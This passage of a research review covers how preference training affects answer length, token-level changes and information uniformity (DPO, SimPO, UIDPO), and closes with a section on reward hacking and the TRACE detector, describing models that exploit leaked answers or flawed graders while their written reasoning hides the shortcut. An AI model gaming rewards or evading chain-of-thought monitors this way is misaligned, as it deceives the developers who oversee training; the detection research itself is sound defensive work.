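Newer training methods can improve a chatbot's scores without making its answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Standard GRPO increased the average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards according to length kept the average at 1,178 while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers can also grow longer when the reward targets something else. Li and Xu (2026) suspect this happened in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* when they rewarded global uniformity alone.

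Reward models have changed too. Fein and colleagues gave five of them pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, with one correct answer and one incorrect answer in each pair. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or a wordier version of the same solution (477 words). An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. A chatbot trained with one of these newer models might cut explanations instead of adding filler.

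Penalizing length can also change a model's confidence and accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so ordinary preference training did not cause the changes.

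Hedging may be part of the explanation. Fein and colleagues found that reward models chose correct answers much less often when those answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Dropping the phrase shortens the answer and raises its reward, and a length penalty adds to the gain. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

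Length is also hard to separate from content in evaluation. The length-controlled win rate, a widely used correction, statistically removes the estimated effect of length from a judge's choices. When Hu and colleagues applied it to concise GPT-4 answers, the win rate was 35.2 percent, compared with 10.8 percent from human raters. For detailed answers, it was 54.1 percent, compared with 61.6 percent. If the extra words contain useful facts, removing the effect of length also removes credit for those facts. Comparing answers of similar length came closer to human judgments, with a win rate of 28.4 percent for the concise answers, compared with 29.6 percent from human raters. But this method cannot show whether the extra content in a longer answer justifies its length.

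### From preferences to information profiles

None of these studies measured how information is distributed within an answer after training. Zhang and colleagues reduced each answer to an average probability, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted choices between pairs, and the training experiments tracked length, reward and accuracy. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) comes closer. It uses a token-based measure of the level and evenness of information and a separate measure of the density of ideas, but it aims to identify low-quality text and does not compare training stages.

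A direct test would use pairs of answers with the same facts and length, where one spreads its information evenly and the other puts most of it near the start. Having reward models and people score the answers would show whether either group prefers one arrangement. Training a single SFT model against those reward models, then measuring its answers with an outside reader, would show whether the preference carries over into the text.

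## Which parts of an answer preference optimization changes most

Preference optimization could change the opening words of an answer more than the rest. It could also lead a model to state the substance of its answer first. Evidence that opening words change does not show that the substance comes sooner. For example, a model that learns to begin with "Thank you for asking!" has changed its opening words but now gives the substance later. Several studies have measured changes in opening words, but there is little direct evidence on the order of content.

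### How DPO's reward adds up over tokens

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio in DPO's implied reward becomes a sum over tokens:

reward = β Σ log [p_new(wₜ) / p_ref(wₜ)] + constant

Each log ratio is the token's surprisal under the reference model minus its surprisal under the trained model. The reward at each position is therefore β times the difference between the text's information profiles under the two models.

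Suppose the log ratios for a five-token answer are 2.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their sum is 3.2, so with β = 0.1 the reward is 0.32, leaving out the constant. The first two tokens account for 3.0 of the 3.2, or 94 percent. Training has made the first token about 7.4 times as likely and the last one slightly less likely. Such percentages become meaningless when large terms cancel. If the last log ratio were −2.5, the first two tokens would account for 375 percent of the total.

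Nothing in the formula favors early tokens. In an example from *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a summary was altered to include a more senior job and a higher salary. The DPO model's token rewards changed at these false details and stayed similar elsewhere. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared earlier checkpoints with the final one and found that the tokens with the largest rewards can also change during training.

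If the trained model writes the text, the average log ratio at a position equals the KL divergence between the trained and reference models there. Graphs of KL divergence by position therefore show where in the model's own answers DPO's reward comes from, on average.

### Token choices in base and aligned models

Most later work on how changes vary by position builds on Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the aligned model's text so far, then checked where the base model ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if that token ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower.

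On average, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal, and 7.8 percent were shifted. The shifted share is slightly above the 5 to 7 percent that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The differences shrank as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the token the aligned model chose had an average rank better than fifth in the base model's list, and by the end the base model often gave that token a probability close to 1.

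Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Some came late in the answer, including the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" was at an unshifted position, and the base model could produce it after the words "Thank you for asking! The". Training had changed the greeting but not the fact, which appeared later because the greeting came first.

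The share of shifted positions understates how much training changes a model. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3 and the aligned model gives it 0.99, the position counts as unshifted as long as "Sure" ranks first in both, although its surprisal has fallen by 1.7 bits. The base model's predictions are also conditioned on the aligned model's preceding text at every step, so one changed word near the start can lead to a completely different answer in which almost every later position counts as unshifted.

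The comparison also does not isolate the effect of preference optimization. Only one of the three aligned models, Llama-2-Chat, was trained with RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct used only SFT, and they showed similar shares of shifted tokens and many of the same shifted words.

### Changes by position after DPO and other training

Two later studies better isolate the effect of preference optimization. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) compared a Llama 3 model after iterative DPO with its SFT checkpoint on instructions from two datasets. The KL divergence between the two models was high for the first tokens and fell sharply as the answer went on. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found the same decline between instruction-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo models and their DPO versions. The instruction-tuned models may already have had some preference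 training, since their developers do not fully disclose it, but the comparison still shows what further DPO changed.

Other kinds of training also change openings most. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards on mathematics problems. More than 83 percent of positions in one Qwen2.5-32B model, and more than 98 percent in another, had almost the same next-token distribution as in the base model. Average divergence from the base model was highest at the start of the answer and rose slightly again near the end, though individual answers varied widely. SFT changed many more positions throughout the answer, but its effect was also larger near the start.

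One likely reason is that more next words are plausible at the opening of an answer. Two models that are nearly certain of the same next word cannot differ much in their predictions. *Nudging* (2024) found that positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 made up 11 percent of the total but included over 80 percent of the positions that alignment had changed. Comparing the divergence at each position with the reference model's entropy there would show whether DPO changes openings more than uncertainty alone predicts.

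Differences between models do not always decline along the answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models without reasoning training. The share of positions where their top choices differed fell to about 0.2, then rose to about 0.3. Within each sentence, it dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens, because the reasoning model often began sentences with words such as "Wait". The difference in size could explain some of the disagreement. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) used reinforcement learning to make scientific writing more accessible. Shifted tokens were concentrated towards the end of the text in one group of models and showed no clear pattern in another.

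### Training on the first part of each answer

Qi and colleagues also tested whether reward models can learn people's preferences from only the start of an answer. They cut both answers in every preference pair to the same fraction of their original length, then trained reward models on the shortened pairs. Three of the four datasets contained mostly model-written answers, and the fourth, SHP, contained human-written ones. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3.1 chatbot after DPO on the shortened Skywork data.

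| Part kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 67.1 | 21.1 |

Training on the first half of each answer worked about as well as training on the whole answer. Training on only the first quarter did not improve the chatbot's win rate, which was 21.5 percent before DPO. The useful information evidently extends well beyond the opening sentence.

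The overall scores also average over large differences between types of question. With Skywork data cut in half, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 73.2 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 77.7 percent. Later steps can also matter when a reward model scores an answer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing reasoning steps made reward models rank solutions less consistently, whereas cutting the question short had little effect.

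Qi and colleagues conclude that early tokens contain most of the signal that distinguishes better answers from worse ones. A simpler explanation is that quality tends to be similar throughout an answer, so any large part of an answer predicts whether people prefer it. Training on only the second half of each answer would help separate these explanations. Neither explanation would show that people prefer the conclusion first, because shortening an answer removes content instead of moving it.

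### Giving earlier tokens more weight

Ordinary DPO gives every log ratio the same weight. Shao and colleagues tried a version, D²PO, that multiplies the log ratio at position t by γᵗ, where γ is a constant below 1. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β Σ γᵗ r_w,t − β Σ γᵗ r_l,t)

where r is the log ratio for each token and σ is the function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability of preference. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The best value in their tests was 0.98, which halves a token's weight about every 34 tokens. In a 500-token answer, the first 100 tokens then have 87 percent of the total weight.

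Shao and colleagues trained three chatbots with DPO and D²PO on the chatbots' own answers, which a reward model had scored. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained chatbots' answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare a chatbot's answers with a baseline's. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, D²PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D²PO |
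|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 53.3 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 62.3 |

D²PO's gains range from 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, but scores on MT-Bench barely changed. Four human evaluators who compared 200 pairs of Gemma answers from each benchmark also preferred D²PO, which won 67 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 69 percent on Arena-Hard, counting ties as half a win.

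The gains may come partly from better control of length. Under ordinary DPO, a long answer can build up a large reward from many small log ratios, but D²PO's weights with γ = 0.98 never add up to more than 50 at any length. Shao and colleagues report that D²PO produced shorter answers than DPO and reduced the imbalance between training pairs with a longer preferred answer and those with a shorter one.

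Other ways of emphasizing early tokens had mixed results on Gemma 2. Counting only the first part of each answer gave 54.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.4 percent on Arena-Hard, barely above DPO. Weights that decreased linearly did little better. A power-law decay, which falls quickly at first and then slowly, reached 57.7 and 71.2 percent on the two benchmarks, but with longer answers than the exponential version. These differences suggest that early tokens are not all that matters.

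Shao and colleagues also found that values of γ above 1, which favor later tokens, performed worse than DPO. But these values make the total weight grow steeply with length, because at γ = 1.01 the token at position 500 has about 145 times the weight of the first. A fairer test would use the successful version's weights in reverse order. None of the benchmarks measured where the substance of an answer appeared, so D²PO's success does not show that its answers put the substance earlier.

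### Do people or reward models prefer the answer first?

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", before identical answers. A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice preferred the answer with "I am a woman." to the one with "I am a man." about 90 percent of the time. A few opening words can therefore sway a reward model, but this is not evidence on how preference optimization distributes information, because the experiment added a sentence about identity and never changed the order of the existing content.

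"Position bias" usually refers to the effect of the order in which a judge sees two complete answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), language-model judges saw each pair in both orders. In 15.0 percent of comparisons they chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 4.2 percent they chose whichever came second both times. This matters for designing an experiment, but it isn't evidence about order within an answer.

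*LLMAdBench* (2026) varied position within an answer by placing an advertisement at different points. When the advertisement was unlabeled, Claude Opus 4.6 gave placement at the end a preference score of 0.69, compared with 0.28 from people. With a label, the scores were 0.85 and 0.36. People may want advertisements and useful information in different places, but the gap between the model's scores and people's is still a reason not to use language models in place of human readers when testing order.

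The closest template for a direct test comes from research on recommendations. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, showed 122 people explanations made of the same six sentences in different orders. Readers answered 86.5 percent of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed what they had emphasized in earlier written responses, compared with 66.0 percent when it followed another reader's responses and 63.9 percent when it followed the other participants' combined responses. The order had no reliable overall effect on whether people accepted the recommendation. The sentences covered matters such as price, access and availability, and no single sentence was the answer, so the experiment did not test answer-first writing. It suggests that the clearest order varies between readers and that a clearer explanation need not change their decisions.

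A direct test would use questions with clear answers and replies of, for example, five sentences, one of which states the answer. Researchers would put that sentence first, third or last and keep the other four in the same order. Every sentence would have to make sense in any position, so none could begin with "therefore" or a pronoun that refers to an earlier sentence. People and reward models would score all the versions, with the display order balanced in side-by-side comparisons. Researchers would also swap two supporting sentences as a control, since some changes in score could come from reduced coherence instead of the answer's position.

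Even a clear preference for answer-first replies would not show that preference optimization produces them. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it, then counting the tokens before each model first states the answer. A token count is better than a relative position, which would make the answer seem to come earlier if a model only added padding at the end.

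## Training a model to control how evenly it spreads information

Preference optimization can change a text's information profile as a side effect of rewarding something else. Li and Xu instead targeted the profile directly with UIDPO, a method that rewards answers according to how surprisal varies from token to token. Earlier work was mixed on whether this would help.

### Earlier evidence on uniformity in generated text

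Wei, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling*, trained small language models in ten languages with a weak penalty for uneven surprisal. They tested two versions of the penalty, based on the global and local formulas given earlier. The better version lowered perplexity on unseen text in every language, by 0.4 to 2.9 percent. In English, the global penalty also lengthened generated text from 22.9 to 24.0 tokens on average and raised the model's total entropy by 14 percent. Too strong a penalty made predictions worse, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the model choosing strange words to keep surprisal even. Predicting text remained the main objective, which limited how far a model could flatten its surprisal profile.

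Two years later, *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?* (Venkatraman, He and Reitter, 2023) tested whether people prefer replies that spread information evenly. The study used GPT-2 fine-tuned on casual conversations, a weak model by current standards with no preference training. Human replies were less uniform than the model's under every sampling method. However, all the surprisal values came from GPT-2, which had generated the model replies but not the human ones. Some of the extra variation in the human replies may therefore reflect words that GPT-2 would not have generated.

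The researchers also collected ratings of 776 replies. Overall, uniformity had almost no correlation with how interesting a reply seemed (−0.04). They then grouped the replies into twelve bands of similar average surprisal and, within each band, correlated uniformity with ratings of interest, relevance and whether the reply kept the conversation going. Seven of the 36 correlations were significant, and in all seven the less uniform replies had better ratings. About two would be significant by chance, and the largest correlations came from bands with at most 24 replies.

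Less uniform replies were more appealing only at some levels of surprisal. One possible reason they were more appealing is that new content tends to create peaks in surprisal. For example, the reply "i'm doing well. how are you?" had an almost even profile and scored 1 out of 3 for interest, while a human reply that also mentioned volunteering was less even and scored 3.

### SimPO

UIDPO modifies SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*. Like DPO, SimPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it needs no reference model. Its reward is the average log probability per token under the model in training:

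reward = (β/N) Σ log p(wₜ) = −β × average surprisal

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer − γ)

The margin γ sets how far apart the two rewards should be. Suppose the preferred answer has an average surprisal of 1.0 nats per token and the rejected one 1.2. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, the rewards differ by only 0.5 and the loss is 0.97. If training raises the averages to 1.5 and 2.1, the difference grows to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.47, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Meng and colleagues observed that larger margins lowered the log probability of preferred answers.

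Dividing the summed log probability by length was essential. The sum falls with every added token, so when the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to compensate. Without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. Removing it also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability from 0.34 to 0.82, and lowered a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 percent.

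Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, but they warn that without a reference model, training could reach a low loss while the text degenerates. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found such instability when they applied a related reference-free objective to newly sampled answers instead of fixed pairs. At 2.8 billion parameters, none of their reference-free runs beat the SFT model, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. UIDPO also has no reference model, but it trains on fixed pairs.

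### The UIDPO reward

Li and Xu kept SimPO's loss and replaced its reward with

reward = β[αG − (1 − α)L]

G is the standard deviation of the token log probabilities over the whole answer, so a high G means a wide global spread. L measures abrupt local changes:

L = (1/(N − 2)) Σ |sₜ − 2sₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₂|

The expression inside the bars is a second difference, which is the difference between one change in surprisal and the next. It is zero wherever surprisal stays level or changes at a constant rate. For the sequence 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, the second differences are 1 − 10 + 2 = −7, 5 − 4 + 4 = 5 and 2 − 8 + 3 = −3. L is the average of their absolute values, which is 5.

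The table applies the reward to five short profiles, with β = 1 and α = 0.25, the weight that worked best.

| Surprisal per token | G | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 1.41 | 5 | −3.40 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.31 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.49 | 2 | −1.38 |

The steady rise scores better than the perfectly even profile, so UIDPO departs here from the original UID hypothesis. Li and Xu argue that long texts naturally move between dense and light passages. They cite *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), which associates good reasoning with local evenness and global unevenness. The last two rows show why they chose second differences. Both profiles have two jumps up and two jumps down of the same size, so the variance of the jumps, an older measure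 of local uniformity, is the same for both.

The reward is the same whether information is concentrated early or late. For example, reversing the steady rise to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves the reward at 0.35. Adding 5 bits to every token also leaves it unchanged. Unlike SimPO's reward, this one depends on the shape of the information profile and not directly on its level.

### Results against SimPO

Li and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 preference pairs. Llama generated the answers and a reward model ranked them, so Mistral learned from another model's text. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, and comparing each one before and after UIDPO isolates the effect of the new preference stage. The table shows the Llama results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

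| Test | Starting model | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | 26.0% | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.3 judge | 45.8% | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.3 judge | 40.8% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 judge | 7.2/10 | 7.3/10 | 7.5/10 |

UIDPO improved greatly on the starting model, but there is no good evidence that it beats SimPO. Li and Xu estimate the error on AlpacaEval 2 at around 2.5 points, about the size of the gap between UIDPO and SimPO with either judge. UIDPO's score of 63.2 was also the best of more than a dozen settings that they scored with the Llama judge, and picking the best of many noisy scores favors UIDPO. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led by 3.9 points.

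The two AlpacaEval comparisons may not use the same UIDPO answers. Those answers average 1,825 in length with GPT-4 as the judge and 1,799 with Llama, although changing the judge cannot change an answer's length. SimPO's answers average 1,861 in both.

Judges also differ in how often they prefer longer answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a judge based on Llama 3 70B chose the longer answer 79 percent of the time when lengths clearly differed, compared with about two-thirds for several GPT-4 judges and 64 percent for people. Length control reduces the effect of length on win rates but doesn't eliminate it. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked a GPT-4 model for concise and then detailed answers, its raw win rate rose from 22.9 to 64.3 percent and its length-controlled rate rose from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. However, length is unlikely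 to explain UIDPO's lead with the Llama judge, because UIDPO's answers were slightly shorter than SimPO's.

### Length exploitation

Li and Xu also varied the weight α and reversed the sign of the global term to reward a narrow spread, as in the original UID hypothesis. The win rates below are length-controlled and come from the Llama judge.

| Reward | Llama win rate | Llama length | Mistral win rate | Mistral length |
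|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.8% | 1,946 | 19.2% | 1,500 |
| Local term only (α = 0) | 59.9% | 1,839 | 34.0% | 1,970 |
| Local plus wide spread (α = 0.25) | 63.2% | 1,799 | 34.3% | 1,550 |
| Local plus narrow spread (α = 0.25) | 21.0% | 1,893 | 31.3% | 2,895 |
| Wide spread only (α = 1) | 32.0% | 1,743 | 9.9% | 812 |
| Narrow spread only (α = 1) | 40.8% | 1,829 | 5.4% | 7,221 |

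When only global spread counted, both models became worse than before training, whichever direction the reward favored. Mistral's answers shrank to an average of 812 tokens when the reward favored a wide spread and grew to 7,221 when it favored a narrow one. (Li and Xu give lengths in tokens, but AlpacaEval's software counts characters, so the unit may be wrong. The ratios are unaffected.)

Li and Xu explain that long nonsense can lower the standard deviation, and the arithmetic supports this. If half the tokens in a 100-token answer carry 0.5 bits each and the other half carry 5.5, the standard deviation is 2.5 bits. Adding 900 repetitive tokens at 0.1 bits each lowers it to about 1.2, although the original answer is unchanged. A short answer has less room for predictable filler, so its standard deviation can stay high.

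But UIDPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so Mistral never received a reward for a long answer of its own. The reward changed the probabilities it assigned to existing text, and the effect on length appeared when it wrote freely. Training may have made Mistral less likely to produce the token that ends an answer. If the chance of stopping at each step falls to about a fifth of its earlier value, answers become roughly five times as long. Li and Xu did not publish the long answers or their standard deviations, so the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

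Adding the local term made training safer but did not fully prevent the problem. With both terms and a larger margin, one Mistral run reached an average length of 4,229. Runs with the next smaller and next larger margins stayed near 1,500, so the increase seems to reflect instability more than a steady effect of the margin. Llama's average length stayed between 1,736 and 1,893 in every run. Li and Xu suggest that Mistral was more vulnerable because Llama had written the training answers.

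Llama's 21.0 percent in the table, with the local term and a narrow spread, deserves little weight because the standard error reported for its raw win rate is 11.4 points. Over AlpacaEval's 805 questions, that error cannot exceed about 1.8 points, so either the 11.4 is a misprint or the score covers only about 15 questions. Li and Xu treat this large error as a sign that answer quality varied severely, and it is their main evidence against combining the local term with the original UID direction. On Mistral, that combination raised the win rate from 19.2 to 31.3 percent, close to UIDPO's 34.3, though with much longer answers.

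### The optional "that"

To see whether UIDPO had made Llama's language more humanlike, Li and Xu returned to the optional "that" in clauses from the Switchboard conversations. They labeled "that" necessary if inserting it reduced the total size of the jumps in surprisal from one word to the next, and redundant otherwise. Suppose the word before the clause has a surprisal of 2 and the clause's first word has a surprisal of 8, a jump of 6. If "that" has a surprisal of 4 and lowers the next word's surprisal to 5, the jumps total only 3, so "that" is necessary.

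A model was correct if it gave "that" a higher probability than the clause's first word when "that" was necessary, or a lower probability when it was redundant.

| | Starting model | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That" labeled necessary | 681 | 798 | 867 |
| Correct when necessary | 495 | 617 | 676 |
| "That" labeled redundant | 4,067 | 3,950 | 3,881 |
| Correct when redundant | 348 | 343 | 345 |
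| Total errors | 3,905 | 3,788 | 3,727 |
| Clauses where "that" was more likely | 4,214 | 4,224 | 4,212 |

UIDPO had the fewest errors, but it was still wrong in 3,727 of 4,748 cases, or 78 percent. Even the improvement is doubtful, because each model's own probabilities determined which choices were labeled correct. The last row, which adds up the published counts, shows that the starting model made "that" more likely than the clause's first word in 4,214 cases and UIDPO in 4,212. These totals are nearly the same, so the models differed mainly in how many of their choices the test labeled correct.

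The test is also biased towards "that". A clause without "that" can begin with "I", "you", "it" or many other words, which split the probability of omission among them. "That" can therefore be more likely than any one of these words even when omission is more likely overall. Speakers in the corpus said "that" in only 20 percent of the clauses, but the test did not compare the models' choices with theirs. UIDPO gave "that" a lower probability than the starting model did in 85 percent of cases, but SimPO lowered it further on average. If the aim is to match how often people omit the word, SimPO moved further in the right direction.

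### Uniformity or predictability?

The local term alone produced 14.1 points of UIDPO's 17.4-point improvement for Llama and nearly all of its improvement for Mistral. This could mean that smoother profiles make better answers, but the local term may also reward predictability, much as SimPO does.

Suppose almost every token in an answer has a surprisal near zero, with an occasional isolated peak of height h. Each peak creates second differences of h, −2h and h, whose absolute values add 4h to the sum in L. In a long answer, L is then about four times the average surprisal, so penalizing L has nearly the same effect as SimPO's reward. Real peaks often come close together, which weakens this relation. The relation could still be strong for Llama, which was scoring text it had generated, because aligned models tend to have low entropy at most positions.

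The training curves in Li and Xu's appendices fit this explanation. The log probability of preferred answers fell during training, faster with larger margins, as it had with SimPO. Preferred answers became locally smoother relative to rejected ones, but their relative global spread narrowed, although widening it would have increased the reward. Both changes would follow if preferred answers became less predictable and rejected answers became even less predictable. Li and Xu attribute the narrowing to the greater weight on the local term. They could test the predictability explanation on their existing data by checking how often L and average surprisal rank the two answers in a pair the same way.

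The study computes log probabilities using only the models under comparison. Neither the main results nor the appendices give information profiles for the trained models' answers. UIDPO's higher win rates therefore do not show that its answers distribute information differently from SimPO's or the starting model's.

A model trained for uniformity can change its score by altering the length or predictability of its text without organizing the content any better. Length is straightforward to address. *InfoDensity* (2026), which rewards reasoning whose entropy falls early and stays low, adds a separate term that favors shorter reasoning. UIDPO still lacks a comparison of newly written answers, matched for length and average surprisal, in which people prefer those with smoother surprisal profiles.

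## Rewards that can be reached early in the reasoning

When UIDPO rewarded only global spread, the trained models got worse. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. One group of detectors looks for signs of it over the course of a text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and a model that has found a shortcut may not need most of that reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to develop a method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation).

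TRACE is meant to detect reward hacking that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. In one example, a puzzle asked how many carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard, and the prompt contained the answer, 0, disguised as the problem number. The model's reasoning reached a gain of 2 carrots, then concluded without any valid step that the maximum was 0.

### From truncated reasoning to an area

TRACE cuts a finished chain of thought at several points, such as 25 or 50 percent of its length. At each cutoff, it forces the model to answer at once by adding a marker that ends the reasoning and begins the final answer. For math problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five forced answers per cutoff and estimated the expected reward as the share that earned the reward. For coding problems, they generated one program per cutoff and used the share of test cases it passed, or 1 if it exploited the loophole.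 The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

Two invented curves show the calculation:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Step-by-step solution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

Each interval adds its width times the average of the rewards at its two ends. The shortcut's area is 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95, and the step-by-step solution's is 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.75) = 0.325. Both models eventually earn the full reward, so the final answer alone would not distinguish them.

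Wang and colleagues set the detector's threshold at the average TRACE score of the model before reinforcement learning, when they assume it does not yet hack. That model mostly solves easy problems, so its score reflects how much reasoning easy problems take. If the trained model needs even less reasoning on harder problems, they classify it as hacking.

### Planted loopholes in math and code

To have known cases of hacking, Wang and colleagues built four flawed training environments:

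| | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer appears as the problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | A correct solution appears, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing "else" passes |

They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning, once in a clean environment and once in one with a loophole. They classified a model as hacking if it earned more reward than its cleanly trained counterpart. They labeled an individual answer a hack if it earned the reward only through the loophole. To test this when the loophole was in the prompt, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. When the loophole was in the grader, they scored the same answer again with a correct grader.

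The paper compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the whole chain of thought and judged whether it was genuine. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, but flagging every answer scores 0.67 if half of the answers are hacks.

When the answers came from separate hacking and honest models, TRACE outperformed the monitor in every setting, by over 65 percent in math and over 30 percent in code according to the abstract. The monitor did badly on the negative-number loophole because the models often reasoned normally and added a minus sign at the end. In one case the reasoning concluded n = 22, but the final answer was −22. TRACE caught such answers because the models already gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early and they were forced to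 answer.

Another test used a single Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to exploit leaked answers. In math, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. But the honest examples in this test included answers to prompts without a leak, so TRACE may partly have detected that the answer was in the prompt. TRACE's F1 also exceeded 0.8 in math when only about a quarter of the training prompts, or half of the grading, had a loophole.

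During training, the TRACE score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat for the honest model. Wang and colleagues also tracked the length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model, but both changed in similar ways for hacking and honest models. KL divergence measures how much a model has changed but not whether the change is an improvement, so the usual penalty on it would not reveal this kind of hacking.

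TRACE cuts written reasoning short, so it can't be used on a model that writes none. With the "else" loophole, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped writing reasoning before its code, so Wang and colleagues left the model out of the results. A model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words would pose the same problem. TRACE therefore fails on the most extreme form of the behavior it is meant to detect, although missing reasoning is easy to notice without it.

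Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They divided answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but not unaided, because the prompt in their appendix included the information that hacking cases typically had hints at the start of the question. The clusters may well still help an investigator.

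*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later reported weaker results for TRACE at checkpoints where hacking had begun but did not yet dominate. TRACE's F1 was about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 early in math training. The study proposes a rival detector based on the model's internal computations, and one of its researchers also worked on the original TRACE study. These lower scores matter more than the near-perfect ones from models that had fully learned to hack, because developers can still stop the training if they detect hacking early.

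### Commitment to an answer without the true reward

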